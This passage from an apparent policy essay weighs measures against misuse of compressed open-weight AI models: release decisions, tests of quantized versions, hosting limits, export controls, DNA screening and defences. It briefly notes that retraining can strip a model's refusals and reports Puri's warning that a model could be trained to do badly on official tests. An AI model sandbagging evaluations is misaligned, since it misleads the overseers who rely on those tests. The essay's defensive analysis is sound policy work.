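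Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and monitor training, but argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. This argument might justify severe restrictions if superintelligence is close, but it would not justify them as a way to reduce phishing.

One country could not achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also say the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

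### Narrower measures

Governments and companies can intervene elsewhere in the chain without suppressing research. The table lists the links set out at the beginning: a published method, available weights, cheap hardware, private use, and harm that monitoring would have prevented.

| Measure | Link it acts on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions that allow for future compression | Available weights | Models already public |
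| Tests of compressed versions | Available weights | People who deliberately remove safeguards |
| Limits at hosting services | Available weights | Private copies and other sites |
| Export controls | Available weights and hardware | Domestic misuse and foreign models |
| Checks on physical materials | Harm | Fraud, hacking and abusive images |
| Stronger defences | Harm | Attacks that are very hard to stop |

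The best time for developers to limit misuse is before they release a model's weights. At 16 bits per weight, GLM-5.3-Flash would take up about 640 GB, yet Unsloth's compressed version fits on a well-equipped laptop. That version is probably weaker than the original, but later compression methods may preserve more of the model's ability. A cautious developer should therefore assume that people will eventually get most of the full model's ability on much cheaper hardware. If that would be unacceptable, the developer can keep the weights private and offer an API, or give copies only to vetted researchers.

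Testing compressed versions of a model takes little computation compared with training one. A developer could quantize the model in the most popular formats and run the same tests of refusals and dangerous abilities on each version. This would catch accidental changes like the ones Kadadekar found in small models. It would not stop anyone from retraining the model to remove its refusals, so developers should also test what it can do without them. Puri wants governments to consider such abilities alongside computation, but warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests.

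The online magazine Tech Policy Press published an argument for a similar middle course, in which open models would not be banned but their developers would have to reduce risks to an acceptable level. That seems reasonable, although it will be hard to decide what level of risk is acceptable when nobody can withdraw a model after its release.

Hosting services can remove copies of dangerous models stripped of their safeguards, and models made for abuse, such as image generators trained on pictures of a particular person. Removal mostly affects casual users. Services should avoid blocking every compressed or altered copy, because nearly all have ordinary uses.

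Export controls work best when the government can identify a few companies or products to control. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The order was effective because Anthropic still held the weights, and no company can disable a model once its developer has published the weights.

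Applying export controls to open models before release would amount to banning open release. Just Security points out that developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Controls on chips are weakened when companies use more efficient methods to work around limited hardware, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives DeepSeek as an example. Chip controls may still delay large training runs, but they are much less useful against someone who already has a gaming card.

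Controls can also backfire. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) warns that American rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

Checks on physical materials work no matter which model someone used. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the design came from Claude, a compressed open model or a textbook. This makes screening one of the best responses to biological misuse, and it doesn't require restricting compression research.

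Most fraud and hacking needs no special materials, so defence is the remaining option in those cases. Leading developers can use their best models to find software flaws, and governments can pay them to do this for hospitals and small utilities. Pilz and colleagues warn that some defences have drawbacks. For instance, protecting people from AI manipulation might require monitoring their private messages.

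Puri also considers watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. They can help with content from commercial services, but people who control a local model can turn them off. A company can protect itself better by requiring staff to call a number they already have to confirm any change of bank details. This takes a few minutes per payment and works however convincing the email or voice was. Puri notes that many organisations lack the money and expertise for better defences, so public funding may help most where the potential victims are small organisations.
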